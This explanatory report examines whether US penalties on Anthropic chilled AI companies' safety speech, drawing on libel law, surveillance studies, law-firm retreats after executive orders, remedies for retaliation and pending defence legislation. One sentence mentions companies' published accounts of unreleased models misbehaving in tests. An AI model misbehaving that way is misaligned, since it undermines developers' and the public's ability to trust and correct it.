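*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), by the law professor Frederick Schauer, is the classic account of the chilling effect and traces it to uncertainty. People whose speech is lawful cannot be sure that officials and judges will agree, and proving it may take years and a lot of money. Some will therefore say less than the law allows. Schauer argued that because courts are bound to make mistakes, the law should prefer wrongly allowing some harmful speech to wrongly punishing lawful speech.

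American libel law protects some false statements about public officials to avoid deterring true ones. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues a newspaper must prove that it knew a damaging statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for the truth. Editors therefore have less reason to drop true stories that they would struggle to prove in court.

AI companies face much of the uncertainty that Schauer described. The two courts that examined Defense Secretary Hegseth's motives disagreed about them. A company that wants to criticise the Pentagon during contract talks cannot know which view the next court will take.

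The law professor Leslie Kendrick challenged this kind of reasoning in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013). Kendrick accepted that some laws deter lawful speech, but doubted that judges know enough about the effect to design precise rules around it. To justify the libel rule as a way to reduce fear, a judge would have to estimate how many true stories a stricter rule would suppress and how many of those the lenient rule allows to be published, then weigh them against the extra falsehoods it allows, and there is little evidence on any of this.

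Kendrick's criticism applies to the Tarnbrook calculation, which depends entirely on the 2% and the $5 million. Nobody knows the real figures, and a modest change in either could reverse the result. The criticism is less damaging to the legal case against retaliation, because a company that the government punishes for its speech has a claim even if all its competitors keep speaking out. A judge can therefore rule for it without estimating how much anyone else has held back.

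### Suing over fear alone

Companies usually cannot sue over fear of retaliation alone. In the leading case, *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), Arlo Tatum and others challenged the US Army's surveillance of civilian politics. Army intelligence agents had attended public meetings, collected newspaper reports and stored information about activists. The plaintiffs argued that the programme's existence discouraged people from taking part in politics.

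The Supreme Court rejected their lawsuit by five votes to four. It held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough and that the plaintiffs had to show a specific present harm or a threat of a specific future one. Their own lawyer had also weakened their case by conceding that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves. People willing to sue the Army are poor examples of people who are afraid of it, and those who were afraid had not sued.

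An AI start-up that cancels a critical report after watching what happened to Anthropic would face the same obstacle. A court would probably dismiss its case unless officials had also threatened the start-up or taken something from it. Anthropic could sue because it had lost contracts and customers. Other companies' freedom to speak depends partly on whether the company that officials penalised is willing and able to fight in court. If Anthropic had signed a deal in March and dropped its lawsuits, there might have been no ruling on the penalties, even if many of its competitors had gone quiet.

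### Self-interested warnings

If AI companies' warnings are mostly marketing, the public loses little when they stop. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour, and Abiri (2026) argued in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that companies' voluntary commitments "persist until they become inconvenient". His example was OpenAI, which spent two years treating advertising as incompatible with trustworthy AI and then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026.

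The best reply is that a penalty for criticism suppresses only those self-interested claims that officials dislike. The Pentagon might punish a company for reporting its model's mistakes, but it would not punish one for exaggerating how well its model works in combat. The public would then hear a more flattering account of AI than before, from companies that are just as self-interested. Legislators are also used to hearing from self-interested witnesses. They can ask for the data behind a claim and invite a competitor to dispute it, but only if someone has made the claim.

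Abiri's own proposal depends on such information. He credited Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but he did not want the choice of bombing targets to rest on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He thought legislatures and the public should decide, and they would decide badly if they didn't know how often the model picks the wrong target. The objection is still a good reason to value test results, which others can check, above a chief executive's predictions about the future of AI.

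### Deterring terms instead of speech

A competitor might instead conclude from Anthropic's experience that it should sign the "all lawful uses" term and can then keep publishing whatever it likes. The evidence gives that reading fair support, since the D.C. Circuit found that the refused term explained the exclusion, and the trade associations were also worried mainly about contracts. A company that gives up its usage limits may make the world less safe, but it is still free to speak.

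This objection is the most serious because it accepts that the penalty deterred other companies and disputes only what it deterred them from doing. Part of the answer is that Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had increased. A careful lawyer who read the memorandum would advise a client both to accept the term and to avoid arguing about it in public.

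Signing an agreement with the military can also discourage a company from speaking. Once a company has agreed that the military may use its model in autonomous weapons, its executives will find it awkward to say that the model is too unreliable for that use. Customers would ask why the company had sold it for that purpose, and the families of people killed by mistake might ask the same.

But this reply applies only to speech about subjects covered by the company's contracts. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon gives a competitor much less reason to keep quiet about chip exports or state AI laws, because officials had tolerated Anthropic's views on both. The chilling-effect argument is therefore strongest for what companies say about the government's use of their models, and much weaker for speech about AI safety as a whole.

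### Publicity for the company that resists

Defying the government may help a company's business by attracting customers who distrust the government and engineers who want to work for a company with principles. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) left open whether Anthropic had acted from commitment, to position itself commercially or to reach a compromise, and whether any commercial gain would make up for the government revenue it lost. If the gain is large enough, a penalty could even encourage other companies to speak out.

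In the Tarnbrook calculation, if the courts did not help, new customers would have to replace more than $750 million of the $1 billion loss before publishing made sense. A famous company might manage that if it were the first to resist. The fourth company to resist would get less attention, and a firm that sells software to other businesses might get none.

Publicity also favours some kinds of speech over others. A chief executive who refuses a Pentagon demand will get news coverage, but a long report on how often a model misreads drone footage probably won't, although Congress might learn more from the report.

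### Staff, academics and evaluators

Other people can speak when a company will not. In March, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). According to Simon Willison's weblog, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter on 28 July asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The February penalties may have discouraged other speech, but they did not stop senior people at two rival companies from publicly petitioning the government together.

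Speaking together can also reduce the risk to each speaker. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes a February letter in which staff accused officials of playing the companies off against each other by making each one fear that a competitor would agree first. The staff argued that this tactic would fail once employees knew one another's positions. They were discussing the Pentagon's demands, but their reasoning also applies to speech. If five developers publish the same warning, a government that needs at least one of them cannot exclude all five.

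Even so, employees are an imperfect substitute for their employers. Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, stressed that everyone who signed the March brief did so in a personal capacity. Microsoft (2026) filed a brief as a company, but it sold products containing Claude and so had its own business to protect. An employee who signs a letter can offer an expert opinion, but usually cannot publish the employer's confidential test results. Some employees may also fear retaliation themselves, since Anthropic has warned investors that officials might act against its staff's visas.

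Academics are freer to criticise, but they mostly have to work with models that companies have already released. Outside evaluators sometimes test unreleased models, but only when a developer gives them access, and the developer may insist on approving what they publish. A developer that is afraid of officials can stop inviting evaluators. Academics and evaluators can replace a company's opinions fairly well, but they are much less able to replace its evidence, especially when a model fails a test that only its developer has run.

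## Is there evidence that AI companies have said less?

A company that decides not to publish a critical report seldom tells anyone, so a chilling effect leaves little evidence. Media Matters was unusual in telling a court under oath that it had dropped a particular story. Companies also change what they say for ordinary reasons. An AI developer that talks less about military AI than it did a year ago may be defending a lawsuit, may have hired a more cautious head of communications, or may have nothing new to report.

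A good test would count companies' statements before and after 27 February 2026, when the President and Hegseth announced the penalties on Anthropic, and compare the change by subject and by company. The subjects would include one that might anger officials, such as how the military uses a company's models, and one that probably would not, such as errors in medical advice. The companies would include developers that sell to the federal government and developers that do not. Fear of officials would be the most likely explanation if the government's suppliers stopped talking about military use but kept publishing about medical errors, while companies with no federal business did not change what they published.

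By early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison showing whether AI companies have said less, whether from public statements, lobbying records or a survey of staff. Lobbying records would be of limited use because American companies must disclose which bills they lobby on and roughly how much they spend, but not which side they take. The best measurements of chilling effects are of internet users who learned of government surveillance in 2013, and law firms that saw President Trump penalise their competitors in 2025.

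### Internet users and surveillance

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, about the agency's monitoring of online activity. In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney, a fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested whether people became more reluctant to read about terrorism on Wikipedia afterward. He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 articles matching keywords such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", which he took from a list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media.

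He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. In simplified form, his model was:

views = a + b × (month number) + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

The number c measures any sudden drop, and d measures any change in the monthly trend. With all 48 articles included, views suddenly fell by about 995,000, or a third of the May total. But two wars in Gaza had greatly increased views of the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the analysis without it. The sudden drop was then just under 25%, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000.

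Traffic to the whole English Wikipedia fell by about 15% in the same month, so only roughly ten percentage points of the drop were specific to the terrorism articles. Penney also looked at articles on security agencies and on infrastructure, which should not have worried readers, and found no statistically significant drop in either group.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In one version of the analysis, traffic to articles on security agencies fell by 19% and traffic to the most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26%, a fairly small gap. The gap widened to 7% against 25% after a correction for the similarity between each month's traffic and the previous month's. The lasting decline also depends on excluding the Hamas article, though there was a good reason to exclude it.

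In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) found a smaller effect in Google searches. They asked people to rate 282 search terms for sensitivity and compared search volumes in eleven countries. Searches for terms that might get somebody into trouble with the government fell, by about 5% according to Penney.

Fear of the government is not proof that people have said less. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed that the government monitored Muslims online, but 89.1% said they had not changed their behaviour. People may not notice or admit such changes, however.

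These studies make it plausible that fear of the government can change lawful behaviour even when officials haven't threatened anyone in particular. But we can't use them to predict what an AI company will do, because a reader loses almost nothing by skipping an article about dirty bombs, while a developer has customers, recruits and investors who expect to hear from it.

### Law firms after the executive orders

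Law firms are a closer comparison because they are also businesses whose competitors the President penalised by name. Four firms sued over his executive orders and won in the district courts. Nine others made deals, pledging about $940 million of free legal work for causes he supported. The rest of the profession had to decide whether to keep suing the government.

Reuters (2025) searched court records for the 50 law firms with the highest revenue and counted lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging a federal agency's decision. A Washington Post analysis, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* (2025), looked at challenges to Trump's executive orders between January and mid-September. The Pro Bono Institute's *Law Firm Pro Bono Challenge Report Signals Stabilization Amid Evolving Landscape* (2026) gives the total amount of pro bono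 (free) legal work at more than a hundred large firms.

| Measure | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 firms' share of suits under the Administrative Procedure Act | Almost 9% of 3,400 (Trump's first term) | About 3% of 865 |
| Large firms' share of suits against executive orders | Roughly 75% (2017) | 15% |
| Top 100 firms' share of immigration suits | About 2.5% (early in Trump's first term) | 0.6% |
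| Total pro bono hours | 4.92 million (2024) | 5.14 million |
| Pro bono hours per lawyer | 55.6 (2024) | 53.8 |

The biggest firms' falling share of lawsuits against the government exaggerates their retreat, because the total number of suits rose so quickly. They filed 9 per cent of 3,400 suits over four years, which is about 300, or 38 every six months. In roughly the first six months of 2025, they filed 3 per cent of 865, or 26. By this rough calculation, they filed about a third fewer suits than before, although their share fell by two thirds.

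Large law firms that readily volunteered to challenge Trump's executive orders in 2017 did not expand this work to match the much greater need for lawyers in 2025. *Nation's biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies*, a Washington Post analysis reposted by beSpacific, says that challengers filed more than four times as many suits as in 2017. If the number of suits had risen from 100 to 400, large firms would have taken 75 in 2017 and 60 in 2025, so their share would have fallen from 75% to 15%. Goodwin Procter took part in five such suits in the opening months of Trump's first term but had filed none in 2025 when Reuters checked.

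In an April 2025 court filing, the National Immigrant Justice Center, a legal charity, said that several of its usual partners had paused new cases because of "messaging from the White House about pro bono involvement in immigration matters". Reuters sent questions to more than 70 advocacy groups. Of the 33 that answered, 27 feared losing access to legal help, and at least a dozen said that firms had already backed away. Groups with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

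At least three firms still agreed to help DC Appleseed, an advocacy group, but only if it kept their names secret. The group's director had read at least 1,000 pro bono agreements over 15 years and had never seen that condition before. Reuters identified firms from the email addresses in court records, so it could not count anonymous help like this.

Reuters also compared old and new versions of the top 50 firms' websites. Seventeen firms had rewritten their descriptions of pro bono work to leave out contentious subjects such as immigration and racial justice. Forty-six had removed or changed references to diversity, but that is weaker evidence that firms were afraid to speak, because a federal agency was investigating 20 large firms for possible hiring discrimination.

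The total amount of pro bono work barely changed, which suggests that firms changed which clients they helped more than how much free work they did. The deals with the White House do not seem to explain the steady total. Wehle (2026), in *Big Law's Billion-Dollar Capitulation*, reports that Kirkland & Ellis had done $11.8 million of the $125 million in free work it promised, or about 12,000 hours at $1,000 an hour. An AI developer could similarly publish as many safety papers as before but avoid writing about the government's own use of its models, and a count of papers would miss the change.

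The chilling effect varied between firms. Skadden and Milbank both made deals with Trump and later joined lawsuits against his administration. But Paul Weiss, which used to help lead legal challenges to Trump, was still "largely on the sidelines" before the November 2026 elections, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026). Four of its competitors had won in court more than a year earlier, but their victories evidently did not reassure every other firm. Law360's *How Nonprofits Are Adjusting To A New Pro Bono Landscape* describes charities turning to small firms, volunteers and their own staff.

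### Why AI companies may behave differently

The experience of law firms shows that a government can frighten a whole industry by penalising a few of its members, but AI developers are in a stronger position in some ways. A government that loses one law firm can hire another, whereas only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and the military wants several of them. Developers also cannot go completely silent on safety, because California's SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish their safety protocols.

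The small number of companies also makes a chilling effect harder to measure. Suppose there are six leading developers, and that by chance each is equally likely to say more or less about military AI from one half-year to the next. At least five of the six would then say less about 11% of the time (7 chances in 64), even if none of them feared retaliation. A researcher who saw five companies say less could not confidently rule out chance. The companies also respond to the same elections, competitors and news, so even if all six said less, that would not prove that the government was the cause.

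Some companies had other reasons to be careful in 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in the autumn, and American securities law limits what a company may say in public during that time. OpenAI was facing lawsuits from several states, and the FTC had demanded marketing materials from both companies. Lawyers usually advise clients in that position to say less.

### Fear and caution in the AI industry

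The best evidence of fear comes from the San Francisco lawsuit, but most of it concerns doing business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that defence contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude, and that many were looking to end it. Anthropic feared losing between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. Investors and business customers had contacted it with worries. A contractor that drops Claude to protect a Pentagon contract is afraid of the government, but may never have intended to say anything about AI safety.

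The trade associations' brief is closer to evidence about speech. It doesn't name the member companies, which, like the anonymous help from law firms, suggests that some companies still want to object but would rather not sign their names. The brief could also be routine, since companies join trade associations partly to avoid taking unpopular positions themselves.

The clearest example of someone softening a statement is Amodei's apology in March for his leaked message to staff. The designation had just taken effect and he was still trying to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, so fear of further penalties may well have influenced him. But he might also simply have regretted what he wrote in anger. He apologised for his tone but kept both of the limits that had caused the dispute.

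The other developers' acceptance of the "all lawful uses" term is poor evidence that the February penalties against Anthropic silenced them. According to Hegseth, no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns before the penalties. Some companies had also started relaxing their military policies much earlier. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic's punishment cannot have prompted these changes. The companies may have wanted the military's business, changed their minds about national security or worried about the government.

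### Companies and staff who spoke up

Several people and companies with something to lose defended Anthropic in public. Just after signing its own agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI said officials should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Microsoft and employees of rival developers backed Anthropic in court, and the July letter on automated AI development showed that staff were still willing to petition the government.

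This is good evidence against the claim that the penalties silenced the whole industry, but weaker evidence about the companies most likely to be afraid. Microsoft and OpenAI are hard for the government to replace, and the employees signed only for themselves. A start-up with one federal customer would have more reason to keep quiet, and nobody would notice its silence.

Anthropic and OpenAI also kept publishing embarrassing information, such as their accounts of how unreleased models had misbehaved in tests. But the companies may have had little choice once outsiders had noticed the incidents. The accounts are therefore better evidence that the companies still disclose serious failures than that they disclose everything they would have disclosed before February.

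Anthropic's commercial record makes the penalties look less frightening than they did in March. The company went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial share sale on record, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Its shares closed up 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Investors bought the shares knowing that the Washington court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion two months earlier.

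A competitor could reasonably conclude that a company can quarrel with the Pentagon and still prosper. But the share sale does not show what the penalties would have cost had they all stayed in force. Judge Lin had suspended the broadest measures after less than a month, and Anthropic might have been worth more without the exclusion. Its success also offers little reassurance to a smaller developer that could not survive a month of lost customers.

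Amodei kept taking public positions on AI safety after the penalties, even once he had shareholders to consider. On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. However, the delay concerned Anthropic's own research, so announcing it carried less risk of retaliation than another public attack on the Pentagon's contract terms would have.

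### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The decision was not a result of government pressure, although its timing could suggest a concession to the Pentagon because it came in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum.

Anthropic gave a different reason, saying that stopping on its own would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. Its critics also blame competition, but judge the company more harshly. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people had signed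 by 24 November.

Both accounts fit the evidence better than fear of the government does. The Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic drop limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, not promises about future training, and Anthropic refused that demand in the same week. The change also came before the penalties, though officials had already threatened the company in the press. Anthropic went on warning about the same dangers afterwards, so the change is best understood as a change in what it was prepared to do.

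### Where a chill would be easiest to find

Nobody has shown that AI companies as a group have said less about safety, and the best-known ones have kept talking about it. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Anthropic's supporters made in court. The penalties frightened contractors and customers, and probably made some suppliers less willing to negotiate limits on military use. If the penalties have silenced anyone, it is most likely small suppliers, or larger ones deciding whether to publish detailed results about how their models perform in government use.

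Researchers could look for a chilling effect in how companies responded to the General Services Administration's proposed contract clause for civilian agencies. A supplier whose published policy conflicted with the clause had an obvious commercial reason to object. If many such suppliers had commented under their own names on earlier purchasing rules but said nothing about this clause, or objected to it only through a trade association, that would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than anything the courts have seen.

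## What protection does a company have, and how might the law change?

A company that wins a retaliation case against the US government usually gets the penalty lifted but no money for what it lost in the meantime. A judge can cancel an order, forbid officials to enforce it and take the company off a blacklist, but will seldom make the government buy from it. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic in San Francisco, for example, left the Pentagon free to find another supplier.

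Courts can forbid an agency to act for certain reasons, but they are badly placed to choose a product for it. In a bid dispute, a judge who finds a mistake will normally make the agency decide again. That happened with the JEDI contract, and the Pentagon chose Microsoft again. A company removed from an approved list is in a better position, because a judge could order a city to put a towing firm like O'Hare back on its list and call the firm when its turn came.

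If a judge cancels a decision because officials skipped a step or reasoned badly, the officials may be able to make the same decision again more carefully. This is harder after a finding of retaliation, but a company that suspects the new reasons are a cover for retaliation has to sue again to prove it.

The victory gives competitors less protection. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiff complete relief. If officials penalised another AI company, it could cite Lin's reasoning, but it would need its own injunction.

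### Damages from the federal government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented to lawsuits asking a court to halt or cancel unlawful agency action, but not to claims for money damages in those lawsuits. It has also consented to claims for breach of contract. When an agency cancels a contract for its own convenience, the supplier can usually recover the cost of the work it has done and a reasonable profit on that work. It can't recover the profit it expected from the rest of the contract, or the profit it lost because private customers left over its dispute with the government.

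A company's other option is to sue officials personally. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home without a warrant. The Court has since become very reluctant to allow such claims for other constitutional violations.

*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) closed that route for retaliation claims. Robert Boule, an innkeeper, said that a Border Patrol agent, Erik Egbert, had thrown him to the ground while checking on a guest. Boule complained to Egbert's superiors. According to Boule, Egbert responded by reporting him to the tax authorities, who audited him. The justices divided over Boule's claim about the use of force, but all nine agreed that he could not seek damages for retaliation.

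Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress, not the courts, should decide whether to create such a remedy. Retaliation is easy to allege because the claim depends on an official's state of mind, and officials who feared personal liability might hesitate to do their jobs. That worry is reasonable in procurement, where rejecting a supplier nearly always disappoints somebody. But Boule's situation also closely resembled that of a business that is investigated after criticising an agency. William Moore's lawsuit against the postal inspectors, which reached the Supreme Court in 2006, would probably fail at the outset today.

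Presidents have even more protection. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst, lost his job after telling Congress about cost overruns on a transport plane, and blamed President Nixon. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts.

Suing officials personally would not compensate a large AI company. Anthropic's lost deals alone were worth far more than most officials could pay. But the threat of even a modest award might make an official hesitate before announcing a penalty on social media.

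A company may also have to pay its own legal bill even if it wins. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a business that defeats the federal government can recover its lawyers' fees if the government's position was not substantially justified. But the main provision excludes companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees. A small start-up might qualify only until its first large investment pushes its net worth over the limit.

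### State and local officials

A company has a better chance of getting compensation from state and local officials than from federal ones. Section 1983, a federal law from 1871, lets people sue officials who use state power to violate their constitutional rights, but it does not cover federal officials acting under federal law. A company of any size that wins a Section 1983 case can usually recover its lawyers' fees too.

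The main obstacle to recovering damages is qualified immunity, which defeated the NRA's claim against Maria Vullo. That defence fails once a court has ruled the same conduct unlawful, so the first victim of a new kind of pressure may recover nothing even if later victims do.

| Who retaliated | Can a court stop it? | Can the company get damages? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Yes | Not for retaliation, though it may have a contract claim |
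| Federal official | Yes, in most cases | No, after *Egbert* |
| State government | Yes, through an order against its officials | No, unless the state consents |
| State or local official | Yes | Yes, unless immunity applies |
| City or county | Yes | Yes, if its policy or a senior decision-maker caused the harm |

Cities and counties cannot claim qualified immunity. In 1975 Newport, Rhode Island, cancelled a licence for two jazz concerts because the promoters had booked Blood, Sweat & Tears, which the council regarded as a rock band likely to attract a rowdy crowd. A state court ordered the city to let the concerts go ahead, but the promoters sold fewer than half the tickets. They sued, and a jury awarded them about $73,000 for their losses and $200,000 in punitive damages against the city. But in *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981), the Supreme Court held that cities don't have to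 pay punitive damages under Section 1983.

State and local legislators are immune from damages suits over their votes, whatever their motives. In *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a city council member and a mayor accused of abolishing an employee's department in retaliation for a complaint. A company in Disney's position therefore could not get damages from the legislators who voted against it, even if they admitted in writing that they wanted to punish it.

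### The months before a ruling

The Newport promoters had a court order before the first concert and still lost half their audience. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction 27 days after the announcements and summary judgment 181 days after them. The D.C. Circuit never suspended the Section 4713 exclusion, and upheld it 206 days after Hegseth signed it.

Suppose officials blacklist a fictional software company, Fenwater, whose customers can leave at any time. Each week after that, 6% of the remaining customers leave, and none return. Fenwater needs 60% of its original customers to cover its costs.

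| Time since the penalty | Share of customers left |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 78% (0.94 multiplied by itself 4 times) |
| 9 weeks | 57% |
| 26 weeks | 20% |

If Fenwater won an injunction after four weeks, it would be smaller but still profitable. By the ninth week it would be losing money, and if it won a complete victory only after six months, it would probably have already closed or signed whatever the officials wanted. Larger developers could survive much longer.

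The lack of damages can help a company get an early injunction. Judges normally refuse one if money could repair the harm later, but a company suing a federal agency can argue that its losses are irreparable because it can never recover them. A Supreme Court plurality also said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, is irreparable harm. Neither argument guarantees an injunction, because the judge must also consider the public interest, as the Washington judges did in April.

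Customers may also stop buying from a company even where the law still allows it. Contractors may still use Claude in civilian work, but lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The advice is sensible for contractors that would struggle to keep two sets of software separate, but it means a penalty can cost a company far more than its legal terms suggest.

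### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could protect suppliers without waiting for the courts to agree about Hegseth's motives. Before Anthropic, the Pentagon had never designated an American company a supply chain risk (Quartz, 2026), so legislators had little reason to consider how it might use that power against one.

Language in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly bill that sets military policy, would reportedly bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Both chambers took up the subject in June. Section 1801 of the House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and section 812 of the Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) are both headed "Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk".

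The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12, with only Democrats opposed, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The Senate committee approved its own bill by 18 to 9, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right to Repair’ Reform*. The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the CHRO Association, which lobbies for company personnel chiefs. These votes are weak evidence of support for the supply chain language, because each was on a whole bill that authorised more than $1 trillion and dealt with subjects as different as warships and the war with Iran.

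On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's version. The committee's announcement did not mention supply chain risk. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had not settled everything. The reported ban was therefore still a proposal. It will become law only if both chambers pass a text that includes it and the President signs that text or Congress overrides a veto, as it did when Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020.

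The ban would fill a gap, because a company penalised for refusing a term may have no free speech claim. The company could then concede that its refusal caused the penalty, as the D.C. Circuit found in Anthropic's case, and still win.

But a ban that amended only Section 3252 would not affect Section 4713, the statute under which Anthropic lost. Officials could also say that they had designated a company because they no longer trusted it, and that its refusal had merely shown them that they couldn't. Emil Michael's memorandum made much the same argument. Even with the ban, a judge would then have to decide which reason was the real one.

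Congress could avoid some of that difficulty by narrowing the definition of the risk. If Section 4713 covered only people who "covertly" manipulate a product, a supplier that openly stated its limits would not be covered, whatever officials thought of it. That would put Judge Henderson's reading into the statute. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading had left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

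### Notice, blacklisting and pressure on speech

Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed a procedural amendment. According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the Pentagon would have to notify domestic suppliers with a facility security clearance when it acted on a supply chain risk affecting them, give them a chance to respond, and report more to Congress. Anthropic had such a clearance, so the rule would have covered it, but many start-ups do not have one. The rule would help most if the Pentagon had to give notice before imposing a penalty.

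Representative Sam Liccardo, also a California Democrat, proposed a broader ban. His amendment to the Defense Production Act would have stopped any federal agency from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports the amendment's defeat and quotes an objection that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not try to do so in an amendment. That is a fair objection to the phrase "high-risk technology", which would be hard to define. It is a weaker reason to let agencies blacklist companies for refusing, because that question has little to do with AI.

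Other proposals would cover retaliation in every industry. The Bivens Act, which Democrats introduced in 2021, would extend Section 1983 to federal officials and so reverse much of *Egbert*. A Republican bill, the Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act, would have barred federal employees from using their positions to press private platforms to censor lawful speech. The House passed it 219 to 206 in March 2023, but it never became law. It would have done little for a company that lost a contract over its own speech.

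Congress has also made some challenges less attractive. According to Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, the defence act for 2026 lets the Pentagon discourage frivolous protests by a supplier that loses a follow-on contract but keeps getting paid while its protest is pending. The aim is reasonable, since such a supplier can profit from a hopeless protest, but it shows that legislators worry about abuse by suppliers as well as by officials.

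### The case against new limits

A supplier's refusal to accept a contract term is sometimes the best available evidence that the supplier is dangerous. Suppose a maker of network equipment refuses to let Pentagon engineers inspect its source code. It may be protecting trade secrets or hiding a back door. A law that forbade officials to act on the refusal would leave the equipment in other contractors' products while officials looked for proof, which they might not find until after an attack.

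The same supplier could use advance notice to destroy records or move its code. Section 4713 addresses this by letting officials act first in an emergency. A stricter rule might remove that exception in the one case where the military needed it. Supporters of the present law can add that courts already review abuse, as Lin did when she cancelled the broadest measures against Anthropic.

These are good arguments against a ban on considering refusals at all, but they are much less persuasive against a rule that a refusal alone is not enough to justify a designation. The Pentagon could then still designate the equipment maker if it had another reason for suspicion, such as unexplained traffic from the equipment or an owner with links to a hostile government. It could also stop buying from the company immediately, since nobody is proposing to make it keep a supplier it doesn't want.

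The Pentagon has other protection against interference. A presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if troops depend on it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A dishonest supplier might ignore that, but the rule addresses the military's fear of losing a model during an operation without labelling anyone a security risk.

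Court review is a weaker safeguard than its defenders suggest, since a company like Fenwater may not last until a judge rules.

### European procurement law

Constantin wrote that this dispute could not have happened in the same way in Europe, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for the military. A developer that refused a military use would rely on its contract and have no designation to challenge. Constantin is right about the AI Act, but European procurement law has its own rules for excluding a supplier.

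The EU's general procurement directive of 2014 lists the grounds on which a public body may exclude a bidder because of its conduct. They include corruption, grave professional misconduct and serious failures under an earlier contract, but not refusing a contract term. A bidder that won't accept the buyer's conditions can lose that contract because its bid does not comply, but it can still bid for the next one. An exclusion for most kinds of misconduct may last no more than three years, and the bidder can end it sooner by proving that it has become reliable.

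A separate 2009 directive on defence and security purchases gives governments more discretion. They may exclude a bidder that lacks "the reliability necessary to exclude risks" to national security, and may rely on secret evidence. A European defence ministry could probably make an argument like Michael's under that provision. But the exclusion would apply only to a particular purchase, and would not let the ministry control how its other suppliers dealt with their civilian customers.

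Review can also happen earlier than in the United States. The buyer must normally wait at least ten days between announcing its choice and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object. A national court or tribunal can suspend the process, cancel an unlawful decision and award damages, although it may consider defence interests when deciding whether to suspend.

Governments can avoid these rules where their essential security interests require it, but courts check whether they do. Austria hired one company to print passports and other official documents without inviting competitors, saying it had to protect secret information. In *Commission v Austria* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria because it had not shown that a competitive tender would have put the information at risk.
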